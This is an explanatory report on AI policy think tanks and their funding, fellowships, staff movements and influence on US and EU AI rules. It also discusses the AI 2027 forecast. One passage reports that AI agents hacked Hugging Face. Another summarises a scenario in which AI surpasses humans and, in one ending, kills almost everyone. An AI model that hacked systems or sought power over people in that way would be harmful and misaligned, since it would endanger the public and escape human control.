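In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings in Fortune. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was then leading an inquiry into how to regulate AI, and the three senators who worked most closely with him on it each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing a licensing system for AI and whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows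 worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two congressional committees that were helping to write AI rules.

These placements are documented, and neither Horizon nor Open Philanthropy denied the funding. Politico described the fellows as part of a network that pushed Washington to focus on long-term risks, and reported critics' fears that this would distract Congress from rules against present harms. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, argued that Open Philanthropy wanted licensing because only a few companies, including some in its own network, could meet the requirements. The New American's *Big money AI tech network has tentacles throughout Washington* repeats her accusation.

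Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, so the connection that Raji described was real. That connection is not evidence of the motive, since a funder that fears advanced AI might also want the companies that build it to be licensed. Congress has not passed Blumenthal's licensing plan. Lazzaro's account also gives no example of a fellow changing a bill to suit Open Philanthropy, though a reporter would struggle to find one, because aides draft in private and senators take the credit.

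Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the funder was separate from Horizon and had no say in selecting, training or placing fellows. He said Horizon's founders had started the fellowship while working as consultants to Open Philanthropy, an arrangement that lasted until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. Zwetsloot also said he had run the fellowship independently from the start. These replies address the charge that the funder gave orders, but not the objection that one private funder with strong views on AI had paid for so much of the government's scarce expertise.

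Zwetsloot's other defence was that people who have worked at AI companies are often critical of them. He agreed with the critics that the government needs such expertise permanently and in-house, and that fellowships are not a long-term solution. Private funding of government staff also predates Horizon. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salary of an official who became chief of staff at the White House science office.

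### Horizon since 2025

By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows. Placing fellows with both parties makes it less likely that Horizon serves one of them, but critics had mostly complained about its views on AI, which both parties might adopt.

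Critics shifted their focus from licensing to chip exports. Horizon's profiles describe one fellow who supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who researched them at the Commerce Department. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. His office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. Banks was a well-known critic of China before he hosted anyone from Horizon, so he might easily have introduced the bill anyway. Congress left the bill out of that year's defence act.

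Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to place its staff in Congress, where they might write its rules. His criticism fits fellows from AI companies better than it fits Horizon, whose known funding comes from philanthropy. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that the fellows disagree about export controls and that some are sceptical of effective altruism. Some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

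It has become harder to see who pays for the programme. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. In Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, the two largest grants for 2024 came from National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable and totalled $10.9 million. Both run donor-advised funds, accounts from which individuals recommend grants to charities. The filings name the organisation that holds the account but not the individual, so outsiders cannot tell whether Horizon has new donors or the same ones giving by another route.

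Horizon now has more than 100 current and former fellows. In July 2026 it was recruiting for a second programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people with government or policy experience in executive branch offices as quickly as possible.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Matheny became president of RAND in 2022, after working on technology and national security in President Biden's White House. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND two grants totalling $16 million, one for fellowships and research on emerging technology and the other for "emerging technology initiatives". The money helped pay for RAND's technology and security policy centre, directed by Jeff Alstott. The $3.4 million for the forecasting platform in 2024 and the $2.5 million for Matheny to spend in 2025 bring the total to $21.9 million, or about $7.3 million a year. That is less than 2 percent of RAND's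 revenue, but it probably mattered a great deal to a new centre with few government contracts of its own.

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI. The disputed part, section 4, required companies to report to the government if they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. They had to describe the training, explain how they protected the finished model from theft and hand over the results of safety tests. The order did not require them to get permission to train or release a model. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' size and location. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

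Days before the signing, Matheny told a staff meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". In December, Politico reported that a senior information scientist and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4, an account the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) later quoted in a letter to Matheny. A RAND spokesman said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND also said that Matheny had no role in writing the order. The extent of RAND's contribution can't be settled without the drafts, which neither RAND nor the White House has published.

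In public testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, six weeks before the signing, Alstott made six policy recommendations. According to the committee's letter, the order included all of them. This is strong evidence that the White House and RAND wanted similar policies, but weaker evidence that RAND persuaded the White House, because Alstott may have recommended measures he knew officials were already considering, and others had also proposed reporting rules that year.

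An AI researcher interviewed by Politico, and quoted by Liberty Nation, accepted that a think tank may help an administration draft its own priorities. But the researcher said that RAND became an "influence operation" by being the first to recommend key provisions. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that RAND exists to research important topics and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023).

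The researcher's distinction would rule out much ordinary think tank work. Ash Carter's study of Soviet warheads, for example, also began with an idea from outside government, and he then helped to draft the law. Funding and disclosure are better grounds for objecting to RAND's role. When an agency commissions RAND, the agency chooses the question and the contract is public. Politico's reporting implied that philanthropic gifts paid for RAND's work on the order. If so, a donor worried about catastrophic AI risks had helped to decide which subjects RAND could advise on. The public learned of RAND's part only from a leaked recording and unnamed sources.

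People at RAND also had ties to companies that would have to report. Matheny was a trustee of the body that helps to choose Anthropic's board until December 2023, and Tasha McCauley, an adjunct at RAND, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Critics said the rules would protect established companies. That worry is reasonable about licensing but less so about section 4, whose general threshold was higher than the estimated computing power used to train any model then on the market. Small companies would have had nothing to report, so nearly all the cost would have fallen on the largest ones.

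Ted Cruz, the Senate committee's senior Republican, sent its letter in September 2024. He asked RAND to name everyone who had worked on the order or had received pay from another organisation while at RAND. Cruz described section 4 as a plan to control speech, although its reporting rules dealt with training, security and safety tests. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, when its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. But his letter shows the political damage to RAND, which gets most of its income from federal agencies and needs both parties to trust it.

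President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending its reporting requirements after less than 15 months. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports the previous September but had not finished it. RAND researchers Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra had warned in an April 2024 paper on AI and false information that a new president could overturn the order, and had suggested that Congress consider something more permanent.

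### From chip smuggling to the Chip Security Act

IAPS wanted its work on chips to lead to a law, which would be harder to undo. The United States bans sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers buy them through companies in other countries and ship them on. In 2024 IAPS published *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which compared ways to check that a chip is where its owner says it is. Regulators could use the results of these checks to find missing chips and decide where to send investigators.

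One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. For a server in Singapore, that rules out mainland China. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer unless someone has extracted the key.

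Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require the Commerce Department to make exporters equip advanced chips with a mechanism that can detect smuggling. IAPS says the bill incorporates its research on location verification, and that another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, incorporates its proposal to reward whistleblowers. The first claim fits the dates, since the paper on location verification came out a year before the Chip Security Act. The best-known IAPS work on smuggling, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), came out in June, a month too late to inspire the bill.

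That paper was also a joint effort. Erich Grunewald, who works at IAPS, and Tim Fist, an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security, wrote it, and the Center, a Washington think tank, published it. Fist had also led an earlier paper with Grunewald, so any credit for the research belongs to both institutes.

The paper did supply arguments for the campaign that followed. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on AI, cited the 140,000 figure without the range when it endorsed the bill. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish foreign policy think tank, also endorsed the bill.

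In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In the committee's press release, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), lead sponsor Bill Huizenga credited technical help from the Trump administration and feedback from industry. The release mentions no think tank, but politicians seldom thank think tanks in press releases, so the omission is weak evidence about whether IAPS helped. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) points to another cause. A week before the vote, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

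The committee's version was also less demanding than the IAPS paper might suggest. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that location signals were only one of about four mechanisms the Commerce Department could choose. It could choose periodic inspections instead, but Rehman notes that companies could move incriminating items off-site before the inspectors arrived unless the inspections were random or at very short notice. The department would have up to a year to impose its first requirements.

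Chipmakers objected mainly on technical grounds. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor and physicist, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions. If Foster is right, IAPS had identified a workable idea two years earlier.

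On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). On 8 December negotiators released a text that included all three bills. The next day, Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that both chambers still had to hold their final votes. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure will probably become law.

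IAPS can reasonably claim to have developed the idea early, explained it to officials and helped document the problem. Its own statement is the only direct evidence that the bill's drafters used its paper. Foster and the other sponsors could have found the idea elsewhere, and the committee might have acted because of the Super Micro case alone. An interview with the aides who wrote the first draft would be better evidence of whether they used the paper than any comparison of the texts.

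### GovAI and the European code of practice

The European Union gave outside experts a formal part in writing its rules. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but leaves most of the details to a code of practice. In September 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, named 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting. Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, was a vice-chair of the working group on how companies should manage risk internally, under Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

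Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. The chairs published three drafts, collected comments on each and released the final code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a company must make different people responsible for managing risks, monitoring them and independently checking that the system works. Jonas Schuett of GovAI had recommended a similar division for AI companies in 2022. He adapted it from the "three lines of defence" that banks already used, so any of the drafters could have known the idea from banking. Several companies had also promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, another of the code's main requirements.

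Anderljung's influence is easier to establish than that of RAND or IAPS, because the Commission announced his appointment before the work began and anyone could compare the drafts and object to them. His seat let him shape the wording directly, but he shared that role with 12 other chairs and vice-chairs, and the published drafts do not show who proposed each change. GovAI's papers may have mattered mainly by making him a credible candidate for the post, as Dafoe's field-building model would predict.

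## 2022 to 2026: fellowships and moves between institutes, funders and forecasters

GovAI and IAPS both run three-month fellowships for people who want to work on AI policy. Fellows get a stipend, a supervisor and a project, and they meet people at the organisations most likely to hire them. People in the field often move between think tanks, AI companies, grantmakers and government, so policy advisers, their funders and the officials who act on their advice may well know one another.

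### From application to placement

GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* describes how GovAI chose fellows for a programme in Washington that starts in January 2027. Applicants whose written applications did well took an automated test of abstract reasoning, which lasted about 20 minutes. In August GovAI paid the remaining candidates to complete a work test. Finalists had a remote interview and reference checks in September, and expected a decision in October.

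The automated reasoning test saves a lot of labour. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, and reading them at ten minutes each would take one person 3,000 hours, or nearly two years of work. The test shows little about policy judgement, so GovAI has to assess that through the work test and interview.

GovAI has no strict degree requirement and accepts some undergraduates. It looks for clear writing, relevant knowledge, good judgement and a serious interest in using one's career to help the world through the arrival of advanced AI. It also wants fellows from across the political spectrum, but people who think such AI is decades away probably rarely apply, so Republican and Democratic applicants may still have similar expectations about AI.

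Fellows choose their own topics. They spend two weeks exploring the policy debates, settle on a proposal with their supervisor's help, and then write a report, opinion article or other piece for a policy audience. They receive $21,000, a desk and help with travel costs. Congressional aides and researchers at other think tanks can sometimes take part while keeping their jobs.

IAPS usually fits fellows into work a mentor is already doing. According to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, applicants who pass the first round complete a written task and a short recorded interview, and finalists have a live interview. IAPS then asks successful finalists which projects and mentors they would like, though a mentor can turn a fellow down. Fellows spend the first two weeks together in Washington and the other ten in Washington, in London or remotely.

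Many of the mentors in IAPS's fellowship work at other organisations. According to IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows*, fellow Bruna Avellar worked with RAND on ways to check that buyers obey US export controls on AI chips. Hamish Low worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to study Russia's place in a world with powerful AI. Su Zeynep Cizem went to The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, and helped launch a call at the UN General Assembly for international limits on AI.

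A placement lets an employer watch someone work for months before deciding whether to hire them. Brendan Halstead built a model of AI progress with the AI Futures Project around the time of his IAPS fellowship, and the project now lists him as a researcher. He did that work as a scholar in MATS, another training programme, so his hiring can't be credited to IAPS alone. Romeo Dean, another former IAPS fellow, is also on the project's seven-person staff.

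Three months is often too short for a fellowship. More than half of the fellows in IAPS's last cohort extended their stay by 4 to 12 weeks. Some presumably needed the time to finish a project, and others may not have had a job to go to.

### About one place for every 200 applications

| Programme | Applications | Fellows | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 0.37% |
| GovAI, 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 0.45% |
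| IAPS, 2025 | More than 5,600 | 29 | Less than 0.52% |

GovAI said that its 81 fellows in 2025 were an increase of 125 percent, which implies 36 in 2024. Its director gave a figure of 74 for 2025, but that counts people in the "full-time" fellowship. The other seven may have been part-time fellows, although GovAI doesn't explain the difference. With 74 fellows, the acceptance rate would be 0.41 percent. IAPS reported 29 fellows, but its page for that cohort names 27, perhaps because two dropped out or preferred not to appear.

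GovAI's applications rose by 86 percent in a year, but this probably overstates the growth of interest in AI policy because GovAI also went from two cohorts a year to three. Applications per cohort rose by 24 percent, from 4,850 to 6,000. Even that comparison is rough because people who start in January apply the year before.

The acceptance rates also don't measure how good the fellows are, because an institute could halve its rate by advertising more widely and still choose the same people. GovAI counts applications, so someone who applied for both London and Washington may be counted twice, and many people probably applied to IAPS as well. Some applicants will have been ineligible, for example because they had no right to work in the United States, where neither institute sponsors visas for fellows.

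### What fellows do next

About 60 percent of GovAI's alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship ends. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary posts or other fields (GovAI includes technical AI safety work in this last group). Alumni from 2025 had already gone to the UK AI Security Institute, think tanks such as the Foundation for American Innovation, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The 60 percent appears to include jobs at AI companies, which a donor who wants more experts in government may not count as successes.

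The figure also describes the smaller cohorts from before GovAI's expansion. GovAI published it early in 2026, when even the fellows who started in January 2025 had been out for less than a year. For the 81 fellows of 2025 to do as well, about 49 would need longer-term jobs, which is more people than GovAI employed at the end of that year.

GovAI collected the figure itself, without a comparison group, so the figure cannot show how many fellows got their jobs because of the fellowship. GovAI picks people who write well, know something useful and want a career in the field, and many of them would have found work in it anyway. A fairer test would compare fellows with candidates who reached the final interview and narrowly missed a place. If half of those candidates had longer-term AI governance jobs a year later, the fellowship would have added about 10 percentage points, or 8 of the 81 fellows.

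A funder's cost for each extra specialist depends heavily on which fellows it counts. At GovAI's average of $215,000 per person-year, 81 three-month fellowships cost about $4.4 million. That is about $90,000 for each of the 49 people with longer-term jobs, but more than $500,000 for each of the 8 whose careers the fellowship changed. The real cost is probably lower, since fellows are paid less than senior staff.

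Even this comparison would miss some effects. Rejected finalists can train at another institute, which would make GovAI's contribution look smaller than that of fellowships in general. A fellow who gets a job may also take it from someone almost as good. GovAI has built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers and could add finalists to it with fairly little effort.

Some people do several fellowships in a row. At least three of IAPS's 2025 fellows had already been fellows or staff at GovAI, and Avellar had come from a programme at Pivotal Research. This may be good training, or a sign that there are more short posts than permanent ones.

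### The 2026 cohorts

IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 people, 10 of them senior fellows, up from 5 of 27 the year before. The senior fellows included Yvette Bourcicot, a former senior civilian official in the US Army; Fabio Garcia, a Marine Corps pilot; and Gabriela Ramos, who led UNESCO's work on AI ethics. People with such backgrounds need to learn more about AI than about how governments work. The cohort also included several undergraduates.

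The cohort ran from June to August, and Rutgers advertised stipends of $15,000 for fellows and $22,000 for senior fellows. For spring 2027, IAPS raised the stipends to $18,000 and $24,000, with $3,000 more for people based in Washington or London. It planned for up to 45 fellows. A senior fellow in Washington would earn the equivalent of $108,000 a year, less than Horizon pays its ordinary fellows to work in government offices. The gap probably matters more to mid-career officials, who may have to give up a secure job for a three-month post, than to students.

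GovAI expected about 100 fellows in 2026, in London and Washington. Its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* was a new London programme for people who want to work in areas such as communications, operations, events or fundraising. Institutes need such staff once they have left a sponsor, as GovAI's own recruitment in 2025 shows. The London programme could also sponsor three-month work visas, which opened it to people from many more countries.

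GovAI also offers one-year posts, called research scholarships, to people with more experience. It had 15 scholars in 2025 and lent some staff to the British technology ministry and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises its members on policy. Turnover is high by design. GovAI named 11 new scholars in its report on 2025, but by November 2026 its *Team* page listed only three of them as staff. Some scholars stay longer, such as John Halstead, who is now GovAI's director of research.

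### Six careers

| Person | Earlier employers | Current post |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | IARPA, as director; CSET, 2019 to 2021; White House, 2021 to 2022 | President of RAND since July 2022 |
| Helen Toner | Open Philanthropy, before 2019 | CSET since 2019, now as interim executive director |
| Jade Leung | GovAI, as a co-founder; OpenAI | Chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute and AI adviser to the prime minister, in both posts by November 2025 |
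| Peter Wildeford | Rethink Priorities, from 2018; IAPS, from 2023 to at least late 2025 | Head of policy at the AI Policy Network by April 2026 |
| Eli Lifland | Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant; Samotsvety, a forecasting group, by 2022 | AI Futures Project since 2024, now as a research lead |
| Jacob Trefethen | Coefficient Giving | OpenAI Foundation by September 2026 |

These six are prominent, so their careers show which moves are possible but not how common they are. Matheny has moved between government and research institutes more than any of the others. RAND (2022) announced his appointment straight after his time at the White House, and he was still its president in April 2026 (RAND, 2026). His career helps to explain how forecasting reached policy research, since he led IARPA, CSET and RAND in turn, and all three ran forecasting projects.

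Lifland came to the field through that platform. He told Ozzie Gooen in *Eli Lifland on Navigating the AI Alignment Landscape* that he and two friends met every weekend to discuss questions on Foretell and on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Their group, Samotsvety, grew to about 15 people and began working for clients, including on a forecast of the existential risk from AI for the FTX Future Fund. Lifland ranks second on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's platform.

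In 2024 Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, began work on the scenario that became *AI 2027*. Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, joined them around the middle of that year, according to AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Lifland. The institute could hire Lifland because of his public record of scored forecasts. Few policy researchers have such a record, because nobody scores briefing papers. But someone who forecasts short-term questions well may not forecast superhuman AI well.

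Wildeford has worked as a researcher, grantmaker and forecaster, sometimes at the same time. He was co-chief executive of Rethink Priorities, managed grants for the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund and was among the best forecasters on Metaculus, according to *Peter Wildeford*, his profile on a forum for effective altruists. He later co-founded IAPS and became its chief strategy officer when Jenny Marron took over as director. Marron had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, according to IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*.

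Wildeford had moved again by 29 April 2026, when the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology (with Peter Wildeford)* (2026) introduced him as head of policy at the AI Policy Network. The network builds support in both parties for policies to prepare the United States for superintelligence, according to MATS's *Peter Wildeford*. He has thus gone from studying policy to campaigning for it, which Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy wanted many more people to do.

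Leung helped run GovAI, then worked at OpenAI, and then joined the British government. She has seen from the inside how an AI company makes decisions, which should help an institute that tests companies' models. But she may also have absorbed the company's assumptions, much as CSET's recruits might have kept those of the intelligence agencies. It isn't clear from her job titles which has mattered more.

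Trefethen moved from one funder to another. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that the OpenAI Foundation had "hired away" Trefethen to lead its work on using AI to prevent and treat disease. That is medical research, but the two funders also overlap in AI policy, including on making society more resilient to AI. Berger said they try to share notes. Staff who have worked for both will make that easier, but an applicant rejected by one may then find it harder to get an independent assessment from the other.

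### Shared boards and advisers

A nonprofit's board can hire and dismiss the director, and it is responsible for how the organisation spends its money. In November 2026 GovAI's board had four members:

- Helen Toner, who runs CSET
- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge and used to work at FHI
- Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who wrote about Chinese AI at FHI
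- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who has been an adjunct at RAND

Toner and McCauley also sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. The philosopher Toby Ord was a fifth member of GovAI's board at the start of 2026 but had left by November. GovAI's British subsidiary has its own board, which in early 2026 consisted of Ord and two GovAI employees.

Toner is well placed to spot work that GovAI and CSET are both about to do, and she knows what officials in Washington want to read. But both institutes have relied on funding from Coefficient Giving, so she oversees one grantee while leading another. If GovAI planned to ask the funder to pay for a new Washington research team, its proposal might compete with one from CSET. She could leave the room while GovAI's board discussed the plan, but GovAI would then lose the advice of the board member with the most experience in Washington.

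Advisers have less power because they don't vote. Epoch AI's *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* lists Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, as a research adviser. It also lists Nitarshan Rajkumar, who was working on international policy at Anthropic in November 2025, as a partnership adviser. Forecasters and companies use Epoch's data, so their advice is valuable. Readers should still know about these ties when one organisation cites another to support its conclusions, since the two may have discussed the question beforehand.

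### What a small, mobile workforce gains and loses

People who change jobs take knowledge with them that is hard to write down, such as how a ministry drafts a regulation or which safety tests a company takes seriously. This is also true of operations staff, whose work is less visible. Abraham Rowe had been chief operating officer of Rethink Priorities, which handles payroll and hiring for several small institutes. In June 2025 he became director of operations at GovAI, which was building its own payroll and hiring departments and gained someone who had done that before. By November 2026 someone else was head of operations, and an institute loses some of what it has learned with each change of this kind.

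People who move between institutions also keep the trust of former colleagues. An official who has worked with a researcher can call them during a crisis and have some idea how much weight to give the answer. In his field-building model, Dafoe counts such trust among the main products of research.

But people who trained together may make the same mistakes. Suppose an official asks ten specialists when AI will reach some dangerous capability and averages their answers. If their errors are unrelated, the average uses ten independent opinions. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the ten shared supervisors and read the same papers, the effective number of opinions is:

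10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

The official would have learned slightly less from ten interviews than from two independent specialists. The correlation in this example is invented, but experts do make shared errors. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, both AI experts and superforecasters expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The two groups had quite different backgrounds, so shared training is not the only cause of shared error, and recruiting from more professions would not eliminate it.

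IAPS's recent cohorts suggest that the field is at least drawing on a wider range of careers. Its 2026 fellows included a philosopher from West Point, a local politician from Potsdam and a former researcher at the conservative American Enterprise Institute. GovAI says its staff, affiliates and alumni have included people from the Heritage Foundation. It is harder to know whether newcomers change the views of people already there or gradually adopt them, especially when a newcomer's next job depends on a supervisor's recommendation.

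Close ties cause the most difficulty in funding. Longview Philanthropy gave money to GovAI in 2025, and Longview's AI programme director, Michael Aird, is also a GovAI affiliate. Toner worked at Open Philanthropy before joining CSET, which Open Philanthropy had paid to open. Wildeford managed grants for a fund that supports effective altruist organisations while running a research charity that came out of the same movement. None of this is evidence of a bad grant. Conflict-of-interest rules can keep a person out of a particular decision, but the remaining decision-makers may also know the applicant.

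A grantmaker in a small field can make better decisions by knowing people well. Open Philanthropy's grant to CSET was partly a bet on Matheny, and someone who had only read the proposal would have had less reason to make it. But familiarity can disadvantage outsiders even if nobody shows favouritism. If two proposals look equally good, a careful funder will usually choose the one whose director it has watched work for five years, because it is less likely to misjudge that person. The unknown director then has no chance to build a record. Fellowships that select partly on tests and paid work give newcomers another way in, though only about one application in 200 succeeds.

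### Governments' trouble keeping staff

Berger told Smith that governments' AI safety institutes have "had a hard time keeping and retaining staff". He argued that philanthropists should pay for technical expertise until governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the people who developed it. Smith had asked him about groups such as Redwood Research, and Berger replied that they clearly would not exist without philanthropy. Coefficient Giving granted Redwood, a nonprofit, $36 million in November 2025. In July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI asked Redwood to help analyse the breach.

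Berger's organisation funds the alternative to government expertise, and he gave no figures for how many people had left or why. His plan could also make the problem worse. A well-funded nonprofit can compete with a government institute for the same few specialists, and people who are happy at the nonprofit may not want to move when a regulator has a vacancy.

In 2025 IAPS mapped where US federal agencies lacked specialists in AI security and what held up their hiring, then proposed a way to bring in extra experts during a national security crisis caused by AI. Such a reserve could work well in an emergency that lasts a few weeks, but agencies would still need permanent specialists because writing and enforcing rules takes years.

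Fellowships can bring people into government or draw them out of it. IAPS's 2026 cohort included Ben Carroll, who works on national security at the UK AI Security Institute, and Calvin Duff, who had spent a decade in the British Foreign Office and had just finished a fellowship at GovAI. Four fellows across the 2025 and 2026 cohorts had worked for USAID, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025, so fellowships may let some former officials keep using their experience. Serving officials may return to their posts with new skills, which benefits the government, or leave for better jobs offered by people they meet.

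## 2025 to 2026: published AI forecasts as policy advice

An institute with few contacts in government can still reach officials by publishing a forecast that people talk about. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, which then had five staff, released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human experts within three years. Other institutes publish the answers of expert panels, or calculate forecasts from past trends and stated assumptions. A scenario is easier to read than either, but a regulator may find a count of large models more useful.

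### Who wrote AI 2027, and who read it

In the scenario, a fictional American company builds an AI system in early 2027 that writes software better than any person. The company runs many copies of it to speed up its research, and China steals the system. By about the end of the year, AI surpasses people at everything. Readers choose between two endings. In one, the race continues and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

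Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the text, and the blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to make it more enjoyable to read. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, hundreds of people reviewed it. They included Helen Toner of CSET, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of the AI industry's promises.

Five months after publishing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project announced $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives a total of $2,035,000. The difference appears to consist of $95,000 the fund had already paid and $500,000 it would pay only to match other donations. Two of the fund's twelve grant evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Zvi Mowshowitz, had reviewed *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project now lists the fund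 and an unnamed "major individual donor" as its main funders.

When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo predicted AI agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so", according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). A footnote to the scenario was more cautious, saying that the story showed roughly the authors' mode (the single most likely date) and that their median was somewhat later. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and still think it 70 percent likely that the event will come later. An official who took the title as the authors' central estimate, a mistake Kokotajlo's remark made easier, would have expected such AI too soon.

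About a million people visited the website. US Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in a May 2025 interview that he had read the scenario, and he is the most senior official to have said so publicly. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, still aimed mainly to speed up American AI development. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House for part of that year, also responded well to the scenario, although his views differ from the authors'.

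The group also runs a four-hour exercise in which 8 to 14 players take roles such as the US president, the Chinese government or the head of an AI company. Congressional staffers, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken part. The exercise begins in April 2027 of the scenario because the authors think that is the last point where the story "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". Most games end with superintelligence, and a few have ended in a world war. The game can show officials how little time they might have to make a decision, but it is not evidence that events will unfold that way.

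### From the length of a task to a date

Behind the story is a model that turns trends into dates. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on coding tasks and then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. That length has been doubling every few months. A simple forecast of when AI will be able to do a much longer task is:

months to wait = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(required length / present length)

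The group's main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Nobody knows what length of task an AI would have to handle to reach that milestone. If today's best model can handle one-hour tasks, a task that takes a working year of 2,000 hours is 2,000 times as long.

| Required task length | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
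|---|---|---|
| 3 working years | 69 months | 50 months |
| 1 working year | 60 months | 44 months |

Kokotajlo made both of these changes to his own estimates in early 2026. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), he shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because new models had kept to the faster recent trend. He cut the required length from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Unlike the first change, which rests on measurements, the second is a judgement, and in the table it shifts the date by six to nine months.

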